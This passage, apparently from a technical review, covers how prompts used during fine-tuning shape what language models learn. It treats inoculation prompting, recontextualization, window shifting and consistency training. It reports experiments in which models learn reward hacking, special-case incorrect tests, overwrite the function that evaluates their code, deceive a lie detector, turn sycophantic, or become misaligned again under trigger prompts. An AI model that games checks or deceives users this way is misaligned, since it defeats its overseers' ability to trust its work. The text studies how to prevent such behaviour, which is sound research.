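| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The test prompt affects how often a model mentions wolves, so rates are best compared within each column. Training with the Qwen prompt raised the rate under that prompt from about 1–2% to 50.4%, and the ChatGPT prompt had a larger effect. With an empty prompt in both training and testing, the rate was only about three percentage points higher than for students trained with other prompts. Direct questions about a favorite animal may miss some of the transfer, since Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" to such questions yet mentioned their animal in everyday answers. Feng and colleagues kept the default prompt throughout, so their stronger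 results don't show that the preference would persist without it.

Nief and colleagues then switched the LoRA changes on and off at individual tokens. When the student had learned a preference for cats or eagles, leaving the changes on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt preserved most of the effect, and switching them off only there removed most of it. Much of what the student learned therefore depended on the system prompt that replaced the teacher's, even though the teacher's prompt had been filtered out of the data and removed from training.

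## When the prompt stays in place during training

A model trained with a fixed prompt in place may come to depend on that prompt, as Nief and colleagues' student models did. If a developer later runs the model without the prompt, some of the trained behavior may still appear. How much appears depends on how much the training data differ from what the model already produces with the prompt, and on how much the model relies on the same weights with and without the prompt.

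### How a change reaches the uncued model

Suppose a model trains on an answer y to a question x, with a prompt C either removed or kept. Two gradients describe which changes to the weights would make y more likely, the first without the prompt and the second with it:

g₀ = ∇ log p_θ(y | x)

g_C = ∇ log p_θ(y | C, x)

Each gradient is a list with one number for every weight. If the learning rate is η, a training step without the prompt adds η · g₀ to the weights, and a step with the prompt adds η · g_C. For a small step, the uncued model's log-probability for y then changes by approximately

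prompt removed: η · ‖g₀‖²

prompt kept: η · (g₀ · g_C)

The first quantity can't be negative, so training without the prompt moves the uncued model toward the training answer. The second is an inner product and can have either sign. It is large when the same weights affect the answer with and without the prompt, and zero when different weights do. Replacing g₀ with the gradient for an answer to another question gives the effect on that question, so the formula also covers leakage to unrelated topics.

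The courtesy example can be reduced to two weights, *a* and *b*. Let the log-odds of a polite answer be *a* without the prompt and *a* + *b* with it. The model starts with a 20% chance of answering politely without the prompt and a 90% chance with it. When the training answer is polite, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the log-odds is 1 minus the current probability of a polite answer. The gradient on *a* is therefore 0.8 when training without the prompt, compared with 0.1 on both *a* and *b* when training with it.

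Now suppose that training continues until the model is polite 99% of the time under whatever prompt it trains with. An irrelevant prompt, which at first has no effect on politeness, provides a useful comparison:

| Prompt in training | Politeness with that prompt | Politeness with no prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20% → 99% |
| Irrelevant prompt | 20% → 99% | 20% → 83% |
| Courtesy prompt | 90% → 99% | 20% → 45% |

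The irrelevant prompt reduces the transfer because b takes up half of the change. The courtesy prompt reduces it for the same reason, and also because it leaves much less to learn. The percentages are only illustrative, since real models have billions of weights that don't divide so neatly, but both effects appear in the experiments below.

### Training on the prompted model's own answers

In the extreme case, the prompt leaves nothing to learn. If the model itself writes the training answers under C, and the developer keeps all of them and trains with C still in place, the average gradient is

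Σ p_θ(y | C, x) · ∇ log p_θ(y | C, x) = Σ ∇ p_θ(y | C, x) = ∇ 1 = 0

with the sums running over all possible answers. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. In the courtesy example, 90% of the answers are polite and push the log-odds up by 0.1, while 10% are rude and push them down by 0.9. The two cancel. With the prompt removed, the same answers produce an average push of 0.9 · 0.8 − 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.70, the same as in the first example of context distillation.

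Identical data can therefore transfer most of a prompt's effect or none of it, depending only on whether the prompt is present in training. Training on a finite set of answers still causes random changes, and the model may memorize answers it sees many times, but neither effect systematically pushes the model's behavior without the prompt toward its behavior with it. Prompted behavior leaks systematically only if the data differ from the prompted model's usual output, for example because a filter removed some answers, a reward favored others, or another model wrote them. OpenAI's reward for the Nerdy personality created such a difference by favoring answers with goblins.

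*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses the same idea in terms of rewards. Training on a set of answers works like rewarding each one by the logarithm of the ratio between its frequency in the data and its frequency in the model's own output. A prompt that already makes those answers common reduces the reward. If 99% of the training answers are polite, the reward for politeness is ln(0.99/0.2), or 1.60, without the courtesy prompt and ln(0.99/0.9), or 0.10, with it.

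### Asking for the unwanted trait

Inoculation prompting uses this effect to limit what a model learns from flawed data. The prompt asks for the unwanted trait and is used only during training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the method independently, in papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on answers to math problems that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. During training, the system prompt was neutral, asked for Spanish or asked for capitals. They then counted how many answers to new questions had only one of the two traits, using two test prompts that the inoculated models had not trained with:

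| Prompt in training | Test prompt | English in capitals | Spanish without capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "You are a helpful assistant." | 1% | 3% |
| Neutral | The same, plus "Be concise." | 2% | 0% |
| Asks for Spanish | "You are a helpful assistant." | 35% | 4% |
| Asks for Spanish | The same, plus "Be concise." | 75% | 0% |
| Asks for capitals | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0% | 100% |
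| Asks for capitals | The same, plus "Be concise." | 0% | 96% |

The model trained with the neutral prompt learned both traits together, so it rarely showed just one. The inoculated models tended to show only the trait that their training prompt had not mentioned, although no training example showed that trait alone. The result was sensitive to wording, since adding two words to the test prompt raised one figure from 35% to 75%.

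Another experiment supports the idea that the prompt works through the behavior it produces. Tan and colleagues first taught a model to speak German when told "You are Alice" and Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers under the Alice prompt, and it still spoke Spanish as Bob. A model that skipped the first stage spoke German as Bob too after the same training.

The method also reduced emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model give harmful or hostile answers on unrelated topics. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples nearly eliminated this effect in GPT-4.1 for three datasets. But the inoculated models still wrote insecure code without the prompt. Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt explained the malice in the data but not the specific coding habit, which the model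 still had to learn.

They found a similar pattern in subliminal learning. Training a model on numbers generated by an owl-loving teacher model raised the share of its answers naming owls from about 10% to 25%. Any training prompt that mentioned owls prevented this increase, even one that told the model to hate them. A prompt about loving birds did not prevent it.

Wichers and colleagues tested four other kinds of flawed data: programs written to pass a single test case, restaurant reviews with a misleading pattern in their ratings, math answers that praised a user who was always right, and toxic but persuasive Reddit replies. Suitable prompts reduced the unwanted trait in all four, with little loss of the wanted skill. Prompts that drew out more of the trait before training tended to prevent it better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90.

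Qwen 2, a base model with no training in following instructions, was an exception. None of the prompts made it cheat on the programming tests before fine-tuning, yet they still reduced the cheating it learned. By the gradient argument, such a prompt should not have reduced what the model learned about cheating at the first step. The model may have learned what the instruction meant early in training, after which the prompt could account for the cheating in the remaining examples. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to write C#, reduced the cheating much less, so the meaning of the prompt mattered.

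### How much of the change crosses over

Wichers and colleagues also measured leakage directly. They defined k as the change in a trait without the training prompt divided by the change with it. If k is roughly constant, then

uncued change = k · (level in the data − level the prompt already produces)

Suppose the training answers score 80 for playfulness, and the model already scores 70 when prompted to be playful. If k = 1, training with the prompt in place adds 10 points both with and without the prompt. A model that scored 30 without the prompt would then score 40, whereas training without the prompt could have raised it to 80.

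They estimated k by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both playful and brief, or both empathetic and playful. A judge model scored eight traits under different training prompts, which gave 32 estimates. The estimates were consistently close to 1, and somewhat lower for large changes. In this experiment, nearly everything the model learned with the prompt also appeared without it, so inoculation worked because the prompt left the model little to learn.

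The formula also predicts side effects. A prompt for playfulness also stopped the model from learning empathy, probably because playful answers are often empathetic. In one case, a prompt produced more of a trait than the data contained, and training then reduced that trait in the model when the prompt was absent.

The value of 1 probably depends on how similar the prompts were. The training prompt might end with "Write a playful response", while the test prompt left out only the word "playful". The model would have been unlikely to behave differently under two such similar prompts.

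### Prompts that bring the trait back

An inoculated model may still show the unwanted trait under other prompts. Tan and colleagues brought back misalignment in models trained on insecure code by telling them "You are evil", and to some degree by telling them "You write secure code". When Wichers and colleagues restored a prompt that asked for the unwanted behavior, two of the six models complied more than models trained without inoculation.

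Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied such triggers systematically. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions with answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions shared an unusual formatting instruction, which the researchers also included in their tests. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. They then trained ten models with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without a system prompt, seven of the ten claimed to be Hitler at most 1% of the time, but the rate was nearly 100% when the training prompt was restored (excluding one model in which inoculation had failed).

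Some prompts that resembled the training prompt also brought back the claim. "When roleplaying, be funny!" did so up to 90% of the time in some models and never in others. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" did so at a substantial rate. But a different training prompt, about answering as a well-known 20th-century person might, suppressed the claim in every run, and only very similar prompts restored it.

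Leakage also varied between behaviors within the same models. They claimed to be Hitler almost exclusively when given the training prompt, but they gave misaligned answers to general questions 6% of the time with no system prompt and 13% with the training prompt. Models trained without inoculation gave misaligned answers 11% of the time.

For models trained on insecure code, the triggers included prompts that most developers would consider safe, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". These prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. In a related experiment, GPT-4.1 models were trained on data in which the user asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. They gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the question came with a similar educational explanation.

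The wording of a prompt is therefore a poor guide to whether it will act as a trigger. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares the model's internal activations. In two sizes of Qwen2.5 and for two behaviors, the prompts that brought back more of the trait produced activations closer to those during training. This similarity predicted the effect better than similarity of wording or meaning did. The finding fits the gradient formula, in which leakage depends on shared computation, but the correlation doesn't show that similar activations cause the leakage.

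*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses an invented token as the cue and finds the same weakness. Negating the training prompt or replacing the token with English synonyms often still produced misaligned behavior, though the strength of the effect differed widely between training runs. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the prompt with a frozen set of added weights during training and reports fewer unexpected triggers.

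### Data closer to the model's own output

The zero-gradient result implies that training should change a model less when the data are closer to what the model writes under the training prompt. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with confidently wrong answers to trivia questions. The training prompt asked for such answers and told the model to handle everything else truthfully. They trained one version of GPT-4.1 on its own answers and another on answers from Qwen3-32B.

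With the training prompt restored, the model trained on its own answers was misaligned on unrelated questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% for the other model. The first model showed no misalignment under a harmless variant of the prompt or under one with the opposite meaning. In further tests, misalignment rose as the training answers became less probable for the model. On-policy data also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially, but not Qwen3-32B.

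The remaining 11.6% doesn't contradict the derivation, because the researchers filtered the data. They knew that unfiltered answers would produce almost no training signal, so they discarded every answer containing a word that began with "a". They also discarded correct answers, refusals and answers that hinted at being deliberately wrong. The filter on "a" favors short answers, since a long English text almost always contains words like "and". The filtered data still differed from the model's usual output, and the experiment can't show how little leakage a lighter filter would have caused.

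Including the reasoning behind the answers helped too. After training on Qwen3-32B's plain answers, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time under the training prompt. The rate was 3.1% when the training answers included their chains of thought, which often explained that the user wanted a wrong answer. Most of that drop did not require the reasoning text, since the rate was 6.3% when the researchers removed the text and left only the empty markers around it.

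Both results may help explain why inoculation has worked well in practice. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90% in reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own answers and reasoning. However, those tests did not include the training prompt. Anthropic has since begun using the method to train Claude.

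### Suppression from a change of prompt alone

Inoculated models are trained with one prompt and tested with another. In the two-weight example, that change alone reduced politeness from 99% to 83%, even though the training prompt was irrelevant to politeness. Riché and Warncke, who had also worked on Tan and colleagues' paper, argue in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026) that the change of prompt accounts for part of the published effect. They use "conditionalization" to mean that a model learns to show a trait mainly when some pattern from training is present.

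Researchers repeated experiments from both 2025 papers in seven setups and added fixed prompts unrelated to the traits, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." In most setups, at least one irrelevant prompt moderately or strongly suppressed a trait. The exception was the Spanish and capitals experiment, in which irrelevant prompts made the traits spread more. Inoculation prompts also often suppressed the trait the researchers wanted to keep.

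One setup closely resembled the experiment in which Wichers and colleagues had found k close to 1. A Qwen2.5 model was trained on playful answers in French after the instruction "Give a playful response to the following message". When the word "playful" was removed from the instruction at test time, the model lost much of the French as well as the playfulness. When tested with no instruction, it showed neither trait, and the same was true after training with an irrelevant prompt. In the test with no instruction, k was close to zero, so k, the share of a change that carries over, isn't a fixed property of fine-tuning.

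Thousands of rephrasings of the inoculation prompt restored most of the French and raised playfulness only slightly. Varied wording gives the model fewer constant features to associate with its training. But in most other setups, rephrasing also brought back the unwanted trait, and with insecure code it removed the benefit of inoculation entirely. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) likewise found that inoculation suppresses traits better with fewer different prompts.

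A prompt can also fail by describing the training data too well. If it specifies exactly the behavior in the examples, the model has almost nothing left to learn from them, including the traits the training was meant to teach. This is the zero-gradient case again, and it can look like successful inoculation in a test that measures only the unwanted trait.

The earlier papers contain evidence against the strongest version of this objection. In Tan and colleagues' insecure-code experiment, neither a meaningless string nor a harmless prompt worded much like an effective one prevented misalignment. Riché and Warncke think inoculation mainly affects the intended trait when it works well, and they don't claim that a change of prompt explains everything. They used one training run for each result and could not determine how much inoculation and the change of prompt each contribute. To find out,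 a developer would need to include an irrelevant prompt as a control.

### A few clean examples without the prompt

When every training example has the same prompt, the model's behavior without the prompt changes only through shared weights. Even a few examples without the prompt can affect that behavior a lot, because they train it directly. Dubiński and colleagues saw this when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. With 90% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, and 25.0% of the time when the system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, as in a coding task. The conversations kept the default behavior safe but did not remove the misaligned response to the coding cue.

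Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, use clean examples more deliberately in a method they call stratified inoculation. In their training sets, 95% of examples showed both a wanted and an unwanted trait, and the other 5% were clean, showing only the wanted trait. They kept the inoculation prompt on the mixed examples and gave the clean ones neutral instructions, unrelated statements or instructions not to show the unwanted trait. They also repeated the clean examples until these made up 25% of training.

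In an earlier post under the same title, Dymkiewicz and colleagues explain that uniform inoculation includes no examples of the wanted trait appearing without the prompt, or of the unwanted trait staying absent under other prompts. The training data therefore don't establish when each trait should appear. Adding clean examples provides both kinds of evidence.

Across six combinations of models and traits, the method leaked less of the unwanted trait than ordinary inoculation and, on average, retained more of the wanted one. The combinations included French paired with capitals, and technical terminology paired with harmful financial advice. Leakage fell even under kinds of prompt that had not appeared in training. It remained higher than in a model trained entirely on clean data, but such data is often unavailable.

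Repetition explains only part of the improvement. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated the same clean examples but kept the inoculation prompt on them, ordinary inoculation also improved, but by less. Giving all the clean examples a single neutral prompt helped on average, and varied prompts reduced leakage further. The clean examples also had to show the wanted trait. When the clean answers in the French experiment were not in French, the model used hardly more French than before training.

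Leakage rose substantially when mixed examples were missorted and received ordinary prompts, because the model then learned the unwanted trait directly in those contexts. Giving clean examples the inoculation prompt by mistake did little harm. It is therefore safer to inoculate every example that might contain the unwanted trait.

By design, the model still shows the trait when given the original training prompt. Replacing some of the inoculated examples with clean answers under that prompt weakened this effect roughly in proportion, so replacing half of them left about half of the effect.

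### Removing the remaining trigger

In a post on *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), a paper they wrote with eight colleagues, Gautam and Shah describe trying to stop an inoculation prompt from triggering misalignment after training. They first trained three open models of 8 to 32 billion weights on dangerous advice about extreme sports, with the prompt in place. The models then gave misaligned answers 28.9% to 40.4% of the time with the prompt and almost never without it.

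Consistency training teaches a model to respond in the same way to different versions of an input. Each inoculated model first answered about 200 questions without the prompt. It then trained on its own answers with the prompt restored, minimizing

L = −log p_θ(y | C, x)

where y is the answer it had written to x alone. Like the penalty that Wang and colleagues used against context harm, this is context distillation in reverse. It is also training with a prompt in place, so it can leak too. In the two-weight example, reducing a trait under the prompt lowers a as well as b, which would make the trait rarer in the uncued model.

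After one pass through the 200 examples, restoring the prompt produced 96% to 100% less misalignment than before. Training on 200 ordinary instructions and answers reduced it only partly, so the improvement didn't come just from further training. The effect also extended to other prompts. Gautam and Shah tried 17, including paraphrases and personas such as a sports professional who skips the disclaimers. For extreme sports, misalignment was at most 3% under every paraphrase and persona. Except under the most direct requests to be malicious, it was at most 4% for medical advice and 2% for financial advice.

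Training a model to disregard one system prompt could make it less responsive to others, but the post doesn't report whether this happened. The method also depends on the uncued model behaving well, since it trains the prompted model to copy that behavior. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) notes that such training can worsen misalignment a model already has, a danger that *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examines. If inoculation fails and the uncued model picks up the unwanted trait, consistency training may spread it to the prompted model as well.

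## Generating under one prompt and training under another

Gautam and Shah's consistency training trains a model to give, with a prompt, the answers it wrote without one. Recontextualization generalizes this to any pair of prompts, one for generating answers and one for training on them. Context distillation is the special case in which the training prompt is empty. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (ICML 2026), Azarbal and colleagues generate answers under a prompt that discourages misbehavior, then train the model on those answers under a prompt that permits it.

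Recontextualization is designed for training with a flawed reward. People tend to rate flattering answers highly, for example, so a preference model trained on their ratings rewards flattery. A developer may know about such a flaw and still have no practical way to collect better ratings. Recontextualization leaves the reward as it is and changes only the prompts.

### The training loop

1. The model answers requests under a prompt that discourages the misbehavior, such as "Be honest to the user".
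2. The flawed reward scores the answers as usual.
3. The training program replaces the prompt with a more permissive one, such as "lie to the user", and updates the weights as if the model had written the answers in response to it.
4. The updated model writes new answers, and the loop repeats.

Either prompt can be neutral, as long as the training prompt is more permissive than the generation prompt. Training on an honest answer then teaches the model to stay honest even when prompted to lie. If the reward favors a dishonest answer by mistake, the model learns to lie when prompted to, and most prompts don't ask for lies. The generation prompt elicits the behavior to be learned, as in context distillation, and the training prompt works like an inoculation prompt.

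### Tests with flawed rewards

In the first of four settings, users asked for a piece of writing and stated a crude measure of its quality, such as the number of keywords. GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 answers to each request, and Azarbal and colleagues trained it on the answer that scored best by that measure. When they used the same prompt for generation and training, the model learned to exploit such measures more, whether the prompt encouraged this, discouraged it or was neutral. When they generated under a discouraging prompt and trained under an encouraging one, exploitation fell by 0.34 points on a ten-point scale, and the quality of the answers stayed at about 9.2 out of 10.

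A general instruction to "overfit" to the evaluation criteria for fun worked better as a training prompt than descriptions of the exact trick for each task, so developers may not need to predict every exploit. But irrelevant training prompts didn't work, and a prompt against overfitting led to the largest increase in exploitation when the generation prompt was neutral.

The second setting used programming problems with three visible tests, one of them incorrect, and a reward that counted the tests passed. Ordinary training raised the share of programs that hacked the incorrect test to as much as 33%. With recontextualization, about 11% hacked it, and more than 53% of the programs were correct. When the evaluation prompt told the model to do anything to pass, the hack rate was above 60% after ordinary training and below 35% after recontextualization.

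In the third experiment, a model could overwrite the function that evaluated its code, and recontextualization kept it from learning to do so. The fourth rewarded Qwen3-8B-Base for both quality and sycophancy. Recontextualization produced less sycophantic answers than ordinary training did, at about the same quality.

An earlier experiment by Azarbal and colleagues shows how such results can mislead. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with a reward based on a lie detector that caught 70% of lies. The underlying labels gave 2 points for an undetected lie, 1 for a truthful answer and −1 for a detected lie. A lie therefore scored −0.1 points on average (0.3 · 2 − 0.7 · 1), so lying could score higher than telling the truth only if the model learned which lies the detector missed. Ordinary training raised the rate of deception by as much as 48.6 percentage points, while generating under an honesty prompt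 and training under a neutral one lowered it by 1.7.

The researchers later found that random training prompts did about as well in this setting. Their reinforcement learning method ignored answers whose probability had changed too much since the model wrote them, and swapping the prompt changed the probability of many answers. The model therefore learned from fewer answers, which limited how far it could move toward deception. The lie-detector result is therefore only weak evidence that the meaning of the prompts mattered.

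Recontextualization is less useful when the reward is accurate. When the reward relied on a detector that caught 95% of lies, the model deceived users 4.4% of the time after ordinary training and 6.0% of the time after recontextualization.

### Reversing the contrast

Generating under a prompt that encourages misbehavior and training without that encouragement has the opposite effect, and in the first setting it raised the exploitation score by 1.3 to 1.85 points. This is ordinary context distillation of a bad prompt, and the filtered reward-hacking experiment showed that it can increase hacking even when every training answer is honest. It also lowered GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 13.6 points, compared with 3.7 after generating and training with a neutral prompt.

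Swapping the prompt can also make individual examples worse to train on. If a model cheats after being told not to, it may acknowledge the rule in its reasoning and then break it. A permissive training prompt explains the cheating but may not explain the defiance, so the model could learn defiance as a general habit. Generating and training under the same permissive prompt would avoid such examples but would produce more cheating for the model to learn from.

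### Weaker instruction following

Recontextualization trains a model on answers that don't fit their prompts. At the start of the lie-detector experiment, about 25% of the model's answers were deceptive, but one version of the training put "Lie to the user" in front of all of them. About three-quarters of the answers therefore didn't follow the instruction.

Azarbal and colleagues measured how much recontextualization weakened instruction following. They used IFEval, a test of instructions that software can check, such as a word limit. In the sycophancy setting, accuracy was 60.1% before training, 57.6% after ordinary training, and 55.4% to 55.5% after recontextualization. Accuracy fell further with the lie detector, from 68% to about 65% after ordinary training and to as low as 51% after recontextualization. GPT-4.1-mini lost less than a point under the strongest contrast, although ordinary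 training had improved its score.

The models also became less likely to misbehave when told to. When told to lie, the Llama model did so about 80% of the time after recontextualization, compared with 88% before training and 97% after ordinary training. This is usually desirable, but it may make it harder for developers to get examples of bad behavior for testing safeguards.

### Window shifting

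If a prompt that opposes the training data makes the model learn more from that data, developers could use the effect to strengthen good behavior. They might train on honest answers under a prompt that invites dishonesty, then ask for honesty when the model is in use. Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh, in *Research note on window shifting training* (2026), tested the idea mainly on response length, which is easy to measure.

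GPT-4.1 answered general instructions under prompts that asked for different lengths. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 500 of these answers, usually with a different length prompt in front, and tested it with prompts ranging from "Respond briefly:" to one that told it to leave no stone unturned. They compared two ratios:

training ratio = average length the original model writes under the training prompt / average length of the training answers

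response ratio = average length after training / average length before training, both under the same test prompt

After averaging over the test prompts, they plotted the logarithms of the two ratios against each other. The points lay close to a line with a slope of about −0.5, which means that

response ratio ≈ (training ratio)^(−0.5)

Suppose the original model's answers average 400 words under the training prompt, but the training answers average 100. The training ratio is 4, and the trained model's answers will be about half as long as before. To match the data under the training prompt, they would have to be a quarter as long. On a logarithmic scale, the average change is therefore about half the gap between the original model's answer length under that prompt and the length of the training answers.

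The change in response length was largest when the test prompt matched the training prompt, and it tended to shrink as the difference between the two prompts' requested lengths grew. The relationship flattened at the extremes, perhaps because a model that already answers briefly has little left to cut. Longer training answers lengthened the model's responses somewhat more than the ratio alone predicted.

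### Weaker responses to length prompts

As in recontextualization, training against the prompt made the model less responsive to it. Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh measured how much the average length varied across test prompts, using the standard deviation divided by the mean. For the original model this spread was 0.81. After training, it depended on both the data and the training prompt:

| Length requested in training | Fairly short training answers | Long training answers |
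|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| Fairly short | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Medium | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Fairly long | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Long | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Very long | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| No length prompt | 0.89 | 0.68 |

The spread stayed near 0.81 when the prompt matched the data. In the worst case, with fairly short answers after requests for very long ones, it fell to 0.29. The two-weight example from the previous section shows why. Training under a prompt changes both the model's general tendency, *a*, and the effect of the prompt, *b*. A model trained on short answers after requests for long ones can fit them by writing less in general, responding less to such requests, or both.

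This loss canceled the practical benefit. When test prompts asked for short answers, GPT-4.1's responses were 19.0% shorter than the original model's after fine-tuning with the best training prompt, and 20.1% shorter after fine-tuning with no length prompt. Putting the training prompt in the system prompt and the test prompt in the user's message seemed to help slightly, but the difference was within the margin of error.

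### The gap rule

Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh propose that the direction and size of an update depend on the gap between the behavior the training prompt already elicits and the behavior in the training data. Tan and colleagues had explained inoculation similarly. The proposed rule takes the formula Wichers and colleagues used for leakage and extends it to any test prompt. The change under a test prompt is the gap multiplied by k, the share that carries over from the training prompt. In the reward terms of *Anatomy of Post-Training*, a prompt that opposes the training answers raises the reward for them, so the model has more to learn.

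The rule puts deliberate and accidental transfer on one scale. In the courtesy example, the model is polite 20% of the time with no prompt, 90% with the courtesy prompt and 10% with a rudeness prompt. The table measures each gap in log-odds and gives the model's politeness without a prompt after training has fully matched the data:

| Training answers | Prompt in training | Gap | If half carries over | If all carries over |
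|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% polite | None | 3.58 | – | 90% |
| 90% polite | Rudeness | 4.39 | 69% | 95% |
| 90% polite | Courtesy | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 99% polite | Courtesy | 2.40 | 45% | 73% |

Context distillation, in the first row, trains the model across the full gap between its unprompted and prompted behavior. Because the model is trained and tested without a prompt, the change doesn't have to carry over from one prompt to another. Recontextualization, in the second row, trains across a larger gap, but the change has to carry over from the training prompt to use without a prompt. In this example, it beats context distillation only if more than about 82% of the change carries over (3.58 / 4.39).

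The last two rows are cue-conditioned fine-tuning. In this case, leakage is zero if the prompt already elicits everything in the data, and it grows as the data move beyond what the prompt elicits.

### How well the rule holds across models

Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh repeated the length experiment on four other models, using the fairly short training answers. R² is the share of the variation that the fitted line explains. The last column compares the shortest responses from any model trained with a length prompt to those from a model trained without one, when both were asked for short answers.

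| Model | Slope | R² | Shortest responses vs. training without a length prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.47 | 0.98 | 1.4% longer |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −0.43 | 0.95 | 9.6% longer |
| GPT-4.1 nano | −0.43 | 0.97 | 9.6% shorter |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.42 | 0.90 | 30.2% longer |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.42 | 0.92 | 27.1% longer |

The slopes are close, so the gap predicts the average shift well in all five models. It predicts a model's response to one particular prompt much less well. When the models were asked for short answers, only GPT-4.1 nano benefited from the method, and the Qwen and Llama models did far worse than with plain fine-tuning. The researchers think that much of the difference comes from poorly chosen training settings, but they didn't test this.

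### The programming result

A second experiment by the same researchers doesn't fit the rule. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 100 correct solutions to programming problems that each came with one wrong test. They trained separate versions with a system prompt that encouraged special-casing the tests, one that tolerated it, one that discouraged it, and no system prompt. These prompts had very different effects on the original model, so the gaps differed widely. By the rule, training under the prompt that encouraged hacking should have produced the most honest model. Instead, all four versions gave similar results, with far less hacking than before under most test prompts.

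One possible reason is that training on honest solutions removes nearly all the hacking whatever the prompt, so a larger gap can't remove much more. The solutions also came from an existing dataset, so they probably differed in many ways from the programs GPT-4.1 usually writes under any of the prompts, and those differences could have outweighed the one the prompts controlled.

Azarbal and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini on its own answers to similar problems and found that the prompts did matter. As Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh point out, a training prompt that encouraged hacking led to less hacking than a neutral one when the test prompt was neutral or encouraged hacking. When the test prompt discouraged hacking, the neutral training prompt led to slightly less. This resembles the length results, in which training against the prompt shifted the average but didn't improve the extreme.

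The rule also depends on measuring the right behavior. In the filtered reward-hacking experiment, some models hacked more even though the data contained no hacks. A gap measured only in hacks would have predicted less hacking in every model. The relevant gap also included the reasoning that came before the code.

### What the gap leaves out

The share that carries over varies too much for the gap alone to predict leakage. It was close to 1 in Wichers and colleagues' test, near zero in a similar experiment by Riché and Warncke, and about a half in the length experiments, judging by the slope. The clearest counterexamples are in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. Irrelevant prompts elicit none of the trained traits, so the gap is as wide with them as with no prompt, yet training with them often confined the traits to the training prompt. In the French and playfulness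 setup, this confinement became stronger with more training data.

Before any fine-tuning, Zhao and colleagues measured how far the model's average activations under each of 15 training prompts were from those under no system prompt. The greater the distance, the more the trained behavior tended to stay with its prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. This may be why habits learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread so widely to other prompts.

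The researchers tested the idea by moving a prompt closer to the default. They had the model write continuations of 8,000 web texts without a system prompt, then trained it on them under a playful mentor prompt, which is itself a form of recontextualization. Next, they taught it reward hacking with the mentor prompt in place. Hacking was 18.5 points more common under the mentor prompt than under others when the first stage was skipped, but the difference was only −0.1 points when it was included.

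In reinforcement learning, a prompt can't elicit an exploit that the model hasn't discovered yet. In *Countdown-Code*, two Qwen models trained with the added line "If you do this without errors, the test will pass perfectly" hacked nearly every problem during training but almost none once the line was removed. Zhao and colleagues had less success with a prompt that encouraged hacking. Before training, their Qwen3-4B never used the available exploit under any of the four test prompts. After training with the encouraging prompt, it hacked 23% to 45% of the time under those prompts, compared with 42% to 55% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The gap rule could explain the difference between the two studies if the line in *Countdown-Code* elicited the hack from the start and Zhao and colleagues' prompt did not.

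Developers can also reduce leakage without changing the gap. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", adding a KL penalty that kept the model's output without a system prompt close to the original model's. The trained model mentioned goblins 61.0% of the time under that prompt and 4.5% under others, compared with 56.0% and 39.4% without the penalty. Both versions used the same data and training prompt, so the initial gap was the same. In their reinforcement learning experiment, a similar penalty held hacking to at most 0.2% under every test prompt and kept most of the gain in accuracy.
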